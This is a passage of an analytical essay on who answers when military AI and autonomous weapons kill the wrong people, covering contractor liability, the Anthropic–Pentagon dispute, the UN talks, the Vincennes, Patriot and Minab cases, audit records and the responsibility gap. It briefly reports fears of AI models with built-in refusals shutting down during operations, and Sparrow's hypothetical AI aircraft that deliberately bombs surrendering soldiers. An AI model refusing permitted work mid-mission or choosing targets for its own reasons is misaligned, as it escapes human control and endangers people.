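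Suppliers have also relied on the combatant activities exception, which protects the government but which some courts extended to contractors. An appeals court did so in 1992 for the makers of the Aegis system, after a US warship shot down Iran Air flight 655. In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court greatly reduced the scope for extending the exception to contractors. A Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built a bomb there. It badly injured a soldier, who sued Fluor for failing to supervise the operative. A lower court blocked the suit because it arose from combatant activities under military command, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside by six votes to three. Even if the military's interest in its combat decisions can displace state law, it would do so only where the conduct can fairly count as the military's own.

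*Hencely* was about supervising a worker, so its effect on weapons makers is uncertain. On its reasoning, a manufacturer should keep its protection if the family complains about the commander's choice of valley, because that was plainly a military decision. The manufacturer would have less protection if it had hidden a fault in the profile.

A manufacturer that loses the defence could still win the case. The family would have to find a court that could hear the claim, prove a defect and show that it caused the death, perhaps with secret evidence and under foreign law. In version B, the manufacturer could also argue that the officer should have noticed the pipes. It has no such officer to blame in version A, so live approval may make a manufacturer harder to sue, even if the officer only glanced before approving.

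Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, warned that contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military, demanding sensitive documents and questioning commanders. An AI supplier would have strong reason to do the same, since the commander's information about traffic could decide the case. Congress could restore the wider protection by statute or limit it further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

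### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how an army uses its product. Anthropic allowed national security agencies to use its Claude models, but its contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on 26 February. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the February and March dates from a court opinion.

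Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave two reasons for its restrictions, that AI isn't yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the restrictions could compromise military operations. Both sides could be right about the risks, since a model may be too unreliable to choose targets alone and a supplier's restrictions may still interrupt a lawful mission.

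Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have ruled out using Claude to run version A, but not version B, which resembles Central Command's reported use of Claude in Iran. The restriction therefore depended on whether somebody approved each target, and didn't by itself ensure that the approver had time to check.

Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"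 during operations. The court was deciding whether the Pentagon had enough support for its finding of a security risk, not whether Claude would be safe in a weapon.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the executive's favour.

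### Whether control over a model brings responsibility

The White House has tried to prevent suppliers from interfering with AI systems already in use. According to its *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, agencies must ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

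Soldiers shouldn't discover during an attack that a company has switched off their software, but the rule that prevents this also covers repairs. Suppose a developer finds that its latest update confuses pipes with rocket tubes. It can't withdraw the update without approval, so its main duty is to warn the Pentagon quickly and clearly. If officials ignore the warning for three weeks, they bear most of the responsibility for the mistakes that follow. The developer still answers for releasing a faulty update, especially if it skipped an obvious test.

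In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that suppliers can shape military decisions without giving orders. A company can build refusals into a model, change its behaviour in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or be the only party able to explain its output. Staff may also gradually adapt their habits to what the model does well. The state remains legally accountable in all these cases. Wei and Shu want it to own the software that sets thresholds, keeps logs and requires human approval, and to treat each company's model as a replaceable part. They suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

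Their design would make it easier to find out who changed what, though they argue this without testing it. It would also remove a possible check. If the state controls every restriction, a supplier that thinks a use is reckless can object or leave, but it can't prevent that use.

A company should be responsible for whatever it actually controls. A developer that can alter the model answers for its alterations and for faults it conceals. It doesn't answer in the same way for the commander's choice of a busy road, which it may know nothing about. But if it knows that an army uses its model to propose targets, it can't reasonably call the model a general-purpose product and ignore how it performs at that task. These are moral judgements, and no general rule of international law makes a supplier liable merely because it could have stopped a use. A supplier's control also doesn't excuse the state,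 which chose to rely on the product and whose forces carried out the attack.

### The UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons mainly concern what states must do. In 2019, the expert group agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. The April 2026 rolling text includes a call for a responsible chain of command. That chain could run through the commander in version A or the officer in version B. The phrase doesn't specify which of them should answer for an error, or whether anyone must compensate the driver's family.

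A binding protocol could still help the family by making a breach easier to prove. If it limited an autonomous weapon's search to one hour, their government would need to show only when the weapon was activated and when it attacked. At present, the government would have to show which precautions had been feasible for a brigade during a battle.

States met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate such a protocol. On the first day, Le Poidevin reported that the US and Russia looked likely to resist (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). Russia also held up the proceedings in a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026).

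Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. A 2022 Chinese paper had proposed a narrower ban, covering only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It defined a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started, so most existing weapons would fall outside the definition.

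Supporters of binding rules were in a clear majority, though the campaign group Stop Killer Robots gives two different totals. It said that 130 countries support a binding instrument and about a dozen, including Israel, oppose one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). At the conference, it counted 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating one.

The majority couldn't outvote the others because the convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the final two days. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included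 the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone from the draft by 3:30 a.m.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028 and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The mandate leaves room for a binding protocol, but any state that objected to the word "negotiate" can object again when the text is ready. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions secured treaties this way, but the United States and Russia never joined either one.

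### Bills before the US Congress

Congress could impose rules on the American military without waiting for the UN. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Liang reports that most of the text comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

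The draft requires supervision, records, a central store of failure reports, a fail-safe way to take manual control, and realistic tests against an enemy that adapts. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. Despite these limits, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

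"Ultimate human responsibility" here is mainly a requirement for how the Pentagon designs and uses its systems. It doesn't specify which human is responsible, and the provisions Liang describes give victims no new right to compensation. The record-keeping rule might help them more. If the munition had to store the data behind its choice of the lorry, an investigator could see whether the profile had failed or the munition had searched outside its limits. A manufacturer whose contract required those records would also find it harder to argue that it had met its specifications if its munition didn't keep them. The records would help the family only if the government released them or a court could obtain them.

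By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

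## What investigations of real errors found, and the records they needed

Investigators have examined a few attacks in which a computer picked the wrong target or showed correct information that people misread. The best documented is a 1988 attack by a ship that recorded its radar data.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Its captain, William Rogers, already had authority to fire on any aircraft that seemed about to attack his ship. The US military had revised its rules for the Gulf to stress this authority after an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark in 1987. The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, but that day a person had to approve any launch.

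At 10.17 an Iran Air Airbus with 290 people on board took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Aegis tracked it correctly. The airliner was climbing along a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and an operator on the Vincennes had left his identification equipment trained on the airfield. He picked up a military code, probably from a plane on the ground, and the crew began to call the airliner an F-14, a fighter that Iran's air force flew. Some of them then reported that it was descending and speeding up.

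Rogers told his superior that he would fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and the superior agreed on condition that he warned it first. The crew broadcast warnings on civil and military emergency frequencies but got no reply. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles. When the airliner was about 10 miles away, roughly 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that it might be a threat, he approved the launch of two missiles, which killed everyone on board.

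In the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, crew members testified that the aircraft had been descending, but the ship's tapes showed that it had climbed continuously to about 12,000 feet. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He attributed much of the error to stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" among people who expected an attack, and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

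The verdict that Aegis "worked as designed" was generous to its screens, which gave the aircraft's altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare several readings to tell whether it was climbing. Aegis also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter to match the one another ship was using. The old number was reassigned to an American jet that was descending far away, and some later analysts suspect that somebody looked up the old number and read out that jet's altitude. The tapes are much better evidence of what the system measured than of what each sailor understood from the screen.

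Aegis might still have shot down the airliner if it had been operating automatically. It would have had the right altitude, but whether it fired would have depended on the rules the crew had given it. A rule to engage any aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas and ignored warnings would have had the same result.

The Navy punished nobody. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, proposed a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his whole period in command.

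### The *Koohi* lawsuit and the settlement with Iran

Some of the victims' families sued the US government and the companies that had built Aegis, arguing that the crew had been negligent and the system was defective. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The judges held that the government's immunity for wartime combat covers undeclared wars and applies even when the military chooses a target unwisely. They extended the protection to the manufacturers because holding them liable would have created a duty of care in combat that Congress had meant to exclude. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Hencely* has since weakened their reasoning for protecting the manufacturers.

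The families therefore lost before any court decided whether the screens were badly designed. A trial might have produced a public account of how Aegis displayed altitude and who at the manufacturers knew about the problem.

Iran did better as a state. It sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, relying on two civil aviation treaties that allow disputes to be taken to that court. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States admitted no liability but agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The payment for a wage earner was 120 times the usual maximum for a civilian death in the Iraq war.

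The payment didn't depend on Rogers having approved the shot. Iran could have brought the same case if Aegis had fired automatically, because the missiles belonged to the US Navy either way. In the launcher case, the lorry driver's government would find it harder to bring a claim, because the aviation treaties don't cover lorries.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and people had a different part in each.

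The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's rules allowed it to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so messages had to go through a neighbouring battery.

Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile. It also sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

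The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found many faults. The computer's criteria were broad enough to match many kinds of missile from around the world, whether or not Iraq had them. The crew's training taught them to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms, and it encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's course would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it.

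This was nominally live approval, but the crew had little time and no independent information, and their training had not taught them how the system tended to fail. The board's findings also placed responsibility on the people who set the criteria, planned the training, shipped the communications equipment late and maintained the transponder, each of whom had made the error more likely. No public record shows that either country punished any of them.

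### The Patriot and the F/A-18

By 2 April, the Army was keeping Patriot launchers on standby as a precaution. That night, near Karbala, a ballistic missile track appeared on the screens. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the track was false and was caused by interference between Patriot radars operating close together.

The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion, ordered the launchers to ready status to prepare for a possible attack. The system was in automatic mode, and only standby status had kept it from firing, so it immediately launched two missiles. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

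US Central Command's simpler public account was that Patriot had mistaken the jet for a missile. The difference affects who is responsible. If the computer misclassified a real aircraft, investigators would look first at the classification criteria, as they had with the Tornado. If there was nothing there, the people who placed the radars so close together have more to answer for. On either account, the director gave an order without knowing that it would cause a launch, so somebody should also have asked who had taught crews what "ready" meant in automatic mode. Again, no public record shows that anyone was court-martialled.

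In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for each of those missiles, even a tiny error rate was likely to kill somebody. Two of the eleven targets in these engagements, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The same problem arose with the lorries in the valley, where the munition's error rate mattered less than the number of lorries.

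The panel also found that the identification equipment had performed badly in earlier exercises and that nobody had fixed it. The panel recommended giving operators more control over a system designed mainly for heavy missile attacks.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media gave a total of 168.

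Much less is public about what came before the strike. According to NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission identified the weapons as Tomahawks, cruise missiles that fly to a location someone has chosen. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that the missile had not strayed from the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. No one outside the US government knows who approved the target, when, or after how long a review.

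The most detailed explanation comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg in June. The Russian state outlet RT summarised their account, and E. Pluribus Unum (2026) reposted the summary on an American web forum as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*, so the version cited here is several steps removed from the original evidence. In this version, the Pentagon's official target database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that it was a school, but recorded the correction in a software tool that was not connected to the official database, and commanders never saw it.

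If that account is true, the error could have happened without any AI. An officer who relied on the official database would have seen a naval facility, whether software or a colleague had put the target on the list. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported in March that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare, but his or her opinion isn't evidence of how the US military chose this target.

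Central Command reportedly used Maven and Claude in the campaign, but no published evidence shows that either proposed, described or ranked the school. AI could have contributed in at least two ways. Software might have copied the outdated entry into a target list, where it looked freshly checked. It might also have produced so many targets that people had too little time to compare each entry with a recent image. Investigators could test both possibilities by finding out which program last handled the entry and how long anyone had it open.

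Several inquiries have looked at the strike:

- Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, wrote on 11 March that the Pentagon had found that the US military fired the missile because of a "targeting error".
- A fuller US investigation also began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, says that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike.
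- On 19 May, according to Shalev, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that this inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.
- The UN mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another city.

Three government watchdogs began a review of the whole Iran war in June (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*).

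The Pentagon does not appear to have published its full findings, though Bloomberg's sources said that investigators had finished in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded their release on 13 July. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would stay closed until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American.

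The UN mission's finding is serious, but it rests on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission had satellite images, video and interviews, but NPR reports that Washington never answered its requests for information. The mission's evidence can show where the missiles landed and that the building was clearly a school, but not what the approvers had read. If the 2019 correction never reached them, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that any of them knew the building was a school. The state is in a weaker position than the approvers, because its own analyst had identified the building correctly seven years earlier and a recent picture might have revealed the mistake.

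So far, nobody has publicly faced punishment, and the United States has announced no compensation. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command has changed its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. That could help if the software compares the official database with new images and with analysts' notes in other systems, but if it checks only the database, it will confirm the same mistake.

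### Whether live approval made anyone more accountable

| Case | Last known human decision | Apparent source of the error | Punishment made public | Compensation made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | The captain approved the launch | The crew misread largely correct data | None | $61.8 million to Iranian families, almost eight years later |
| Tornado | The crew chose to fire | The computer misclassified the jet | None | None |
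| F/A-18 | The director ordered launchers to ready status | A false or misclassified missile, then an automatic launch | None | None |
| Minab | Unknown | Reportedly an uncorrected database entry | None so far | None so far |

Live approval made Captain Rogers more accountable in one respect. Everybody knew he had made the decision, and he had to explain it to an inquiry that could have recommended punishing him. In the F/A-18 case, the director had given an order but had not decided to fire, so there was no comparable decision to explain.

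Rogers's approval did not lead to any greater penalty, though. He also had an excuse, because he sincerely believed that he was defending his ship and several of his crew had told him so. Whoever approved the Minab strike may have a similar excuse if the file described a naval facility. An approval identifies the person to question, but that person may have trusted information that somebody else supplied.

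These cases can't show how often live approval leads to punishment. Only three of the inquiries have published detailed findings. Even if half of all such errors led to punishment, there would be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three cases. All four cases involve the US military, and people remember them because they were terrible. The many times an operator correctly refused to fire have left much less evidence.

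The victims also differ in how likely anyone was to sue over their deaths. Iran had the means and motive to sue for its citizens, but Britain was unlikely to sue its closest ally over two airmen, and American law largely prevents service members' families from suing the government over deaths on duty. None of the weapons worked like the munition in version A, which searches for its own target on land without supervision.

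Strikes in which people identified the target have also had very different consequences for those involved. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged none of them with a crime. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody. So even without AI, one cannot predict the consequences just from knowing that a human approved the attack.

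### The records each arrangement needs

Fogarty's inquiry would probably have reached a different conclusion without the ship's tapes, because the crew's sworn testimony supported the captain. An investigation of the launcher case would need equivalent records. Some would be the same whether command authorised the action in advance or an operator approved it live, but the most revealing ones would differ.

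| Record | Version A: the munition acts alone | Version B: an officer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | A copy of what was on the munition at launch | Copies of every program between the camera and the screen |
| Test results | Error rates on similar roads, and who received them | The same, plus how many planted errors reviewers had caught |
| Target profile | The exact profile and the match it required | The exact profile and the score threshold |
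| Operating limits | The limits in the order and the limits in the munition | The drone's search area and any rules on who could approve |
| Who signed | The commander and the operator, with times | The officer, any second approver and any adviser |
| Sensor data | What the munition detected, including vehicles it rejected | The whole video, and not just the frame on the screen |
| What people saw, and for how long | The commander's traffic report and the operator's last update | The screen itself, what the officer opened, and for how many seconds |

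Version A needs a record of the operating limits as ordered and another of the limits as entered, because a person can enter them wrongly. The sample order ended the search at 1600. If the munition attacked at 1630, its clock might have failed, or the operator might have typed 1700. A clock failure would point to the manufacturer and a typing error to the operator, but the order alone wouldn't show which had happened.

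For version B, suppose the pipes were visible in 11 of the video's 40 seconds, and the log shows that the officer opened the lorry's file at 14:20:05 and approved the strike at 14:20:23 without playing the video. If the brigade's rules required a replay, the investigator has good evidence of dereliction. If the log instead shows that the officer watched all 40 seconds, the investigator should ask about training or the quality of the picture.

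Timing logs alone don't show how carefully an officer considered a strike. An officer can stare at a screen for a minute while thinking about something else, or approve a file in five seconds after discussing it with an analyst for ten minutes. Armies would need to keep the relevant messages and voice recordings too. They should also record refusals, so that investigators can tell whether an officer who approved a strike in 18 seconds had turned down similar ones just as quickly, and with good reason.

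Engineers can use stored software and sensor data to repeat the decision. If the same profile matches the pipes again, the profile probably caused the error. If it doesn't, they can look for a damaged sensor or an unrecorded version. This works less well for a language model, which may answer the same question differently the second time. Investigators would need a copy of the model, everything it had received and its original answer.

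### Deveraux's investigations and mishap database

Deveraux wants the military to decide how it will investigate errors before an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. He says an investigation should cover the whole mission, from how staff identified the target and chose the munition to the final decision, and the team should include people who can diagnose technical faults. He draws on a list of possible causes by Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, that includes poor design, inadequate tests, bad intelligence, operator error and interference by the enemy. An investigator who starts with that list is less likely to examine only the operator's actions.

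He also suggests reporting every mission that uses such a weapon, whatever the result, because a count of mistakes means little without a count of uses. Suppose one brigade makes three wrong attacks out of 20 and another makes six out of 300. The first made fewer mistakes, but its error rate was 15 per cent, against 2 per cent for the second. Investigators using a database that contained only mishaps would have focused on the second brigade, even though the first had the higher error rate.

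Reports also have to reach somebody who must act on them. In Bloomberg's account of Minab, the analyst recorded the correction, and in the Patriot case people had seen the identification equipment fail in exercises. Deveraux proposes sending the lessons to everyone involved in developing, training with and using the weapons. That would be a start, but each recipient could easily assume that someone else will act. Each report should name a person who has to fix the fault or explain in writing why they haven't.

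Deveraux models his proposed mishap database on the way the US military manages aviation safety, but he doesn't discuss the fact that the services often run two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak freely, and a separate legal investigation collects evidence that commanders and courts can use. A database that copied only the safety board might prevent the next error but hide facts that the driver's family needed, while operators might not report near misses at all if it copied only the legal investigation. Armies probably need both kinds of inquiry, and both should have access to the raw sensor data and logs, since those records don't depend on witnesses being willing to speak freely.

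He accepts that a commander or operator need not lose their job over an unintended engagement. This is reasonable when the investigation finds careful work and bad luck, and it should encourage reporting. But a force that made this leniency its general policy would repeat the pattern in the table above, where investigators identified failures at many levels and nobody answered for any of them.

### Audit trails

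US policy requires autonomous weapons to be "auditable" and their workings to be explainable to the people who use them. Deveraux doubts that engineers can always explain what modern machine learning does, and expects policy to rely more on auditing after the event. An audit can often establish what went into the system and what came out, even when nobody can explain what happened in between. But it can't prevent the first harm, so it can't replace testing.

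An ordinary software log may also show that a program had permission to act, but not who had the authority to give that permission or who is liable for the result. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this the "legal attribution gap". They mainly discuss AI agents in business and government, but their definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons.

They propose a register that ties every AI system to at least one identified legal person, meaning a human or an organisation. Each system would carry a digital legal document, readable by software, that sets out what the system may do. A program would check each action against the document and keep a record. In version A, the document could contain the commander's order. The munition could then check the area, the time and the number of attacks, and the record would link its attack to that order rather than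 to a general permission to use loitering munitions.

The proposal would have spared the driver's family from having to find out whose munition it was and who had authorised its flight. The driver would still have been attacked, because the munition was inside its limits and the attack would have been authorised under the document. Investigators might also treat the registered person as guilty, since the commander's name would be on the record for every error, including those that came from the profile. The record should therefore also name whoever approved the profile and the tests. Blycha and colleagues leave empirical validation as one of their open questions, and it would be hard to start that work on a battlefield.

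### Secrecy, destroyed weapons and suppliers' data

Even complete records are of limited use if only the armed force can see them. The public version of Fogarty's report did not disclose that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, who had been the top US military officer at the time, acknowledged this on television in 1992, after journalists investigated. The ship's location affects how one judges Rogers's decision to put it there and Iran's claim against the United States, though it doesn't change what he saw on the screen.

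An enemy who read the launcher profile could disguise its launchers, which is a good reason to keep the profile secret but a much weaker reason to withhold the conclusions. An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance could examine the full records and publish who had failed to do what. This would also address Central Command's large say in who examined the operations it ran, since it ordered both the Vincennes inquiry and the Minab investigation.

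A loitering munition destroys its own evidence when it explodes, unless it has time to transmit it first. Suppose it has ten seconds between its decision and the explosion, and a radio link that carries 100 kilobits a second. A 50-kilobyte picture would take four seconds to send and would reach the brigade, but a 200-kilobyte one would take 16 seconds and be lost. If the enemy were jamming the link, neither would arrive.

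The brigade can still save copies of the software, profile and limits before launch, and send a second drone to film what the munition hits. Munitions that find no target are also valuable evidence, because their data shows how many lorries the profile correctly ignored. Deveraux interprets US policy as requiring a weapon to return to base or destroy itself if it can neither complete its mission nor get new instructions. Self-destruction would erase the data in its memory, which is reason enough for it to return whenever it safely can.

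Suppliers hold some of the other records. A company that runs a model on its own computers may replace the version the army used, delete old inputs under its normal rules, or refuse to hand over information it regards as a trade secret. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how such records could become unavailable. In March, a week after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended in early September. To determine whether Claude was used in a strike in February, an investigator would need the prompts, the answers and preferably the same version of the model. Removing the software doesn't necessarily delete any of these, but it isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon kept them.

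An army can avoid most of this trouble by writing a contract that requires the supplier to deliver the logs as they are created, keep each software version for a fixed number of years, and answer investigators' questions even after the contract ends. It should also keep a copy that neither the supplier nor the unit that used the software can reach, because either might benefit if the records were lost after a wrongful strike.

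## Whether advance authorisation leaves a responsibility gap

Complete records can show what everyone did before the munition hit the lorry, but not whether any of them deserves blame. The alleged responsibility gap concerns moral blame, so the argument for it would matter even if criminal law had no gaps.

### The argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias wrote that people who run an ordinary machine according to its manual normally answer for the results, while the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual. He thought machines that keep learning after they leave the factory would upset this division. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings, and nobody in the building had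 told it to.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that for reasons of its own deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and in any case they couldn't predict what the machine would learn. The commander's orders influenced the machine but didn't determine what it did. Sparrow argued that we can't hold the machine responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

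Together, the two papers suggest this argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it.
2. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, no human controls or foresees which particular target it attacks.
3. The weapon can't be responsible either.
4. So when it wrongly kills somebody, nobody is responsible.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon whose killings typically leave nobody responsible.
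6. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

Only Sparrow defends the last two steps. Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to find a new way to deal with the gap. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible, but objects to weapons that make this normal. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why.

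The munition in version A differs somewhat from the weapons both authors had in mind. It doesn't learn during its flight, and it follows a profile that people wrote rather than reasons of its own. Sparrow says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. An AI agent that planned its own attacks would be closer to his example. But the second premise is still true of version A in a plain sense, since nobody decided that this lorry should be hit.

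In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) counts a case as a responsibility gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. Suppose low sun on wet pipes made the munition mistake a lorry for a launcher, and would have misled a careful pilot too. We wouldn't blame the pilot, so no blame is missing when the munition makes the same mistake. But an explanation is missing, because the munition can't, as the pilot could, tell an inquiry why the lorry had looked like a launcher.

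### Accepting a risk

The most direct reply is that commanders who knowingly take a risk are responsible for what comes of it. Himmelreich defends a version of this using a definition of control. He says a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if the commander gave a certain order and would not occur otherwise. The commander in version A doesn't control the driver's death, because in many similar situations the munition would have found a launcher first. But the commander does control whether drivers in the valley face a risk of death, since they face it if the munition flies and not otherwise. Himmelreich thinks this control helps ground the commander's responsibility.

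The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), not the Army lawyer of the same surname, reaches a similar view without the formal definition. He holds politicians and commanders responsible for the unjust harm a weapon does if they used it when they knew or should have known that it was unpredictable. One of his examples is a weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. He still wants to prohibit weapons that no human can supervise, so one can reject the gap argument and still oppose version A on other grounds.

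Matthias anticipated the appeal to statistics in a footnote about lifts, where he says that a good average doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. In a sharper form of this objection, two commanders give the same careful order on equally busy roads. One munition hits a launcher, and the other hits a lorry and kills someone. If each commander controlled only the risk, they seem equally blameworthy, and nobody seems responsible for the death itself.

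That is a real puzzle, but it is not specific to machines. If two drunk drivers take the same risk on the way home and only one hits and kills a pedestrian, most people still hold that driver responsible for the death. Sparrow accepts that artillery officers answer for shells that land off target, but argues that a smart weapon is supposed to do more than scatter its shots, and that it is unfair to hold officers responsible for choices a machine really made. The munition in version A, however, made its "choice" by comparing shapes and heat with a profile. From the commander's position, its error rate is much like the spread of a gun's shells, except that it also depends on how many lorries are in the area.

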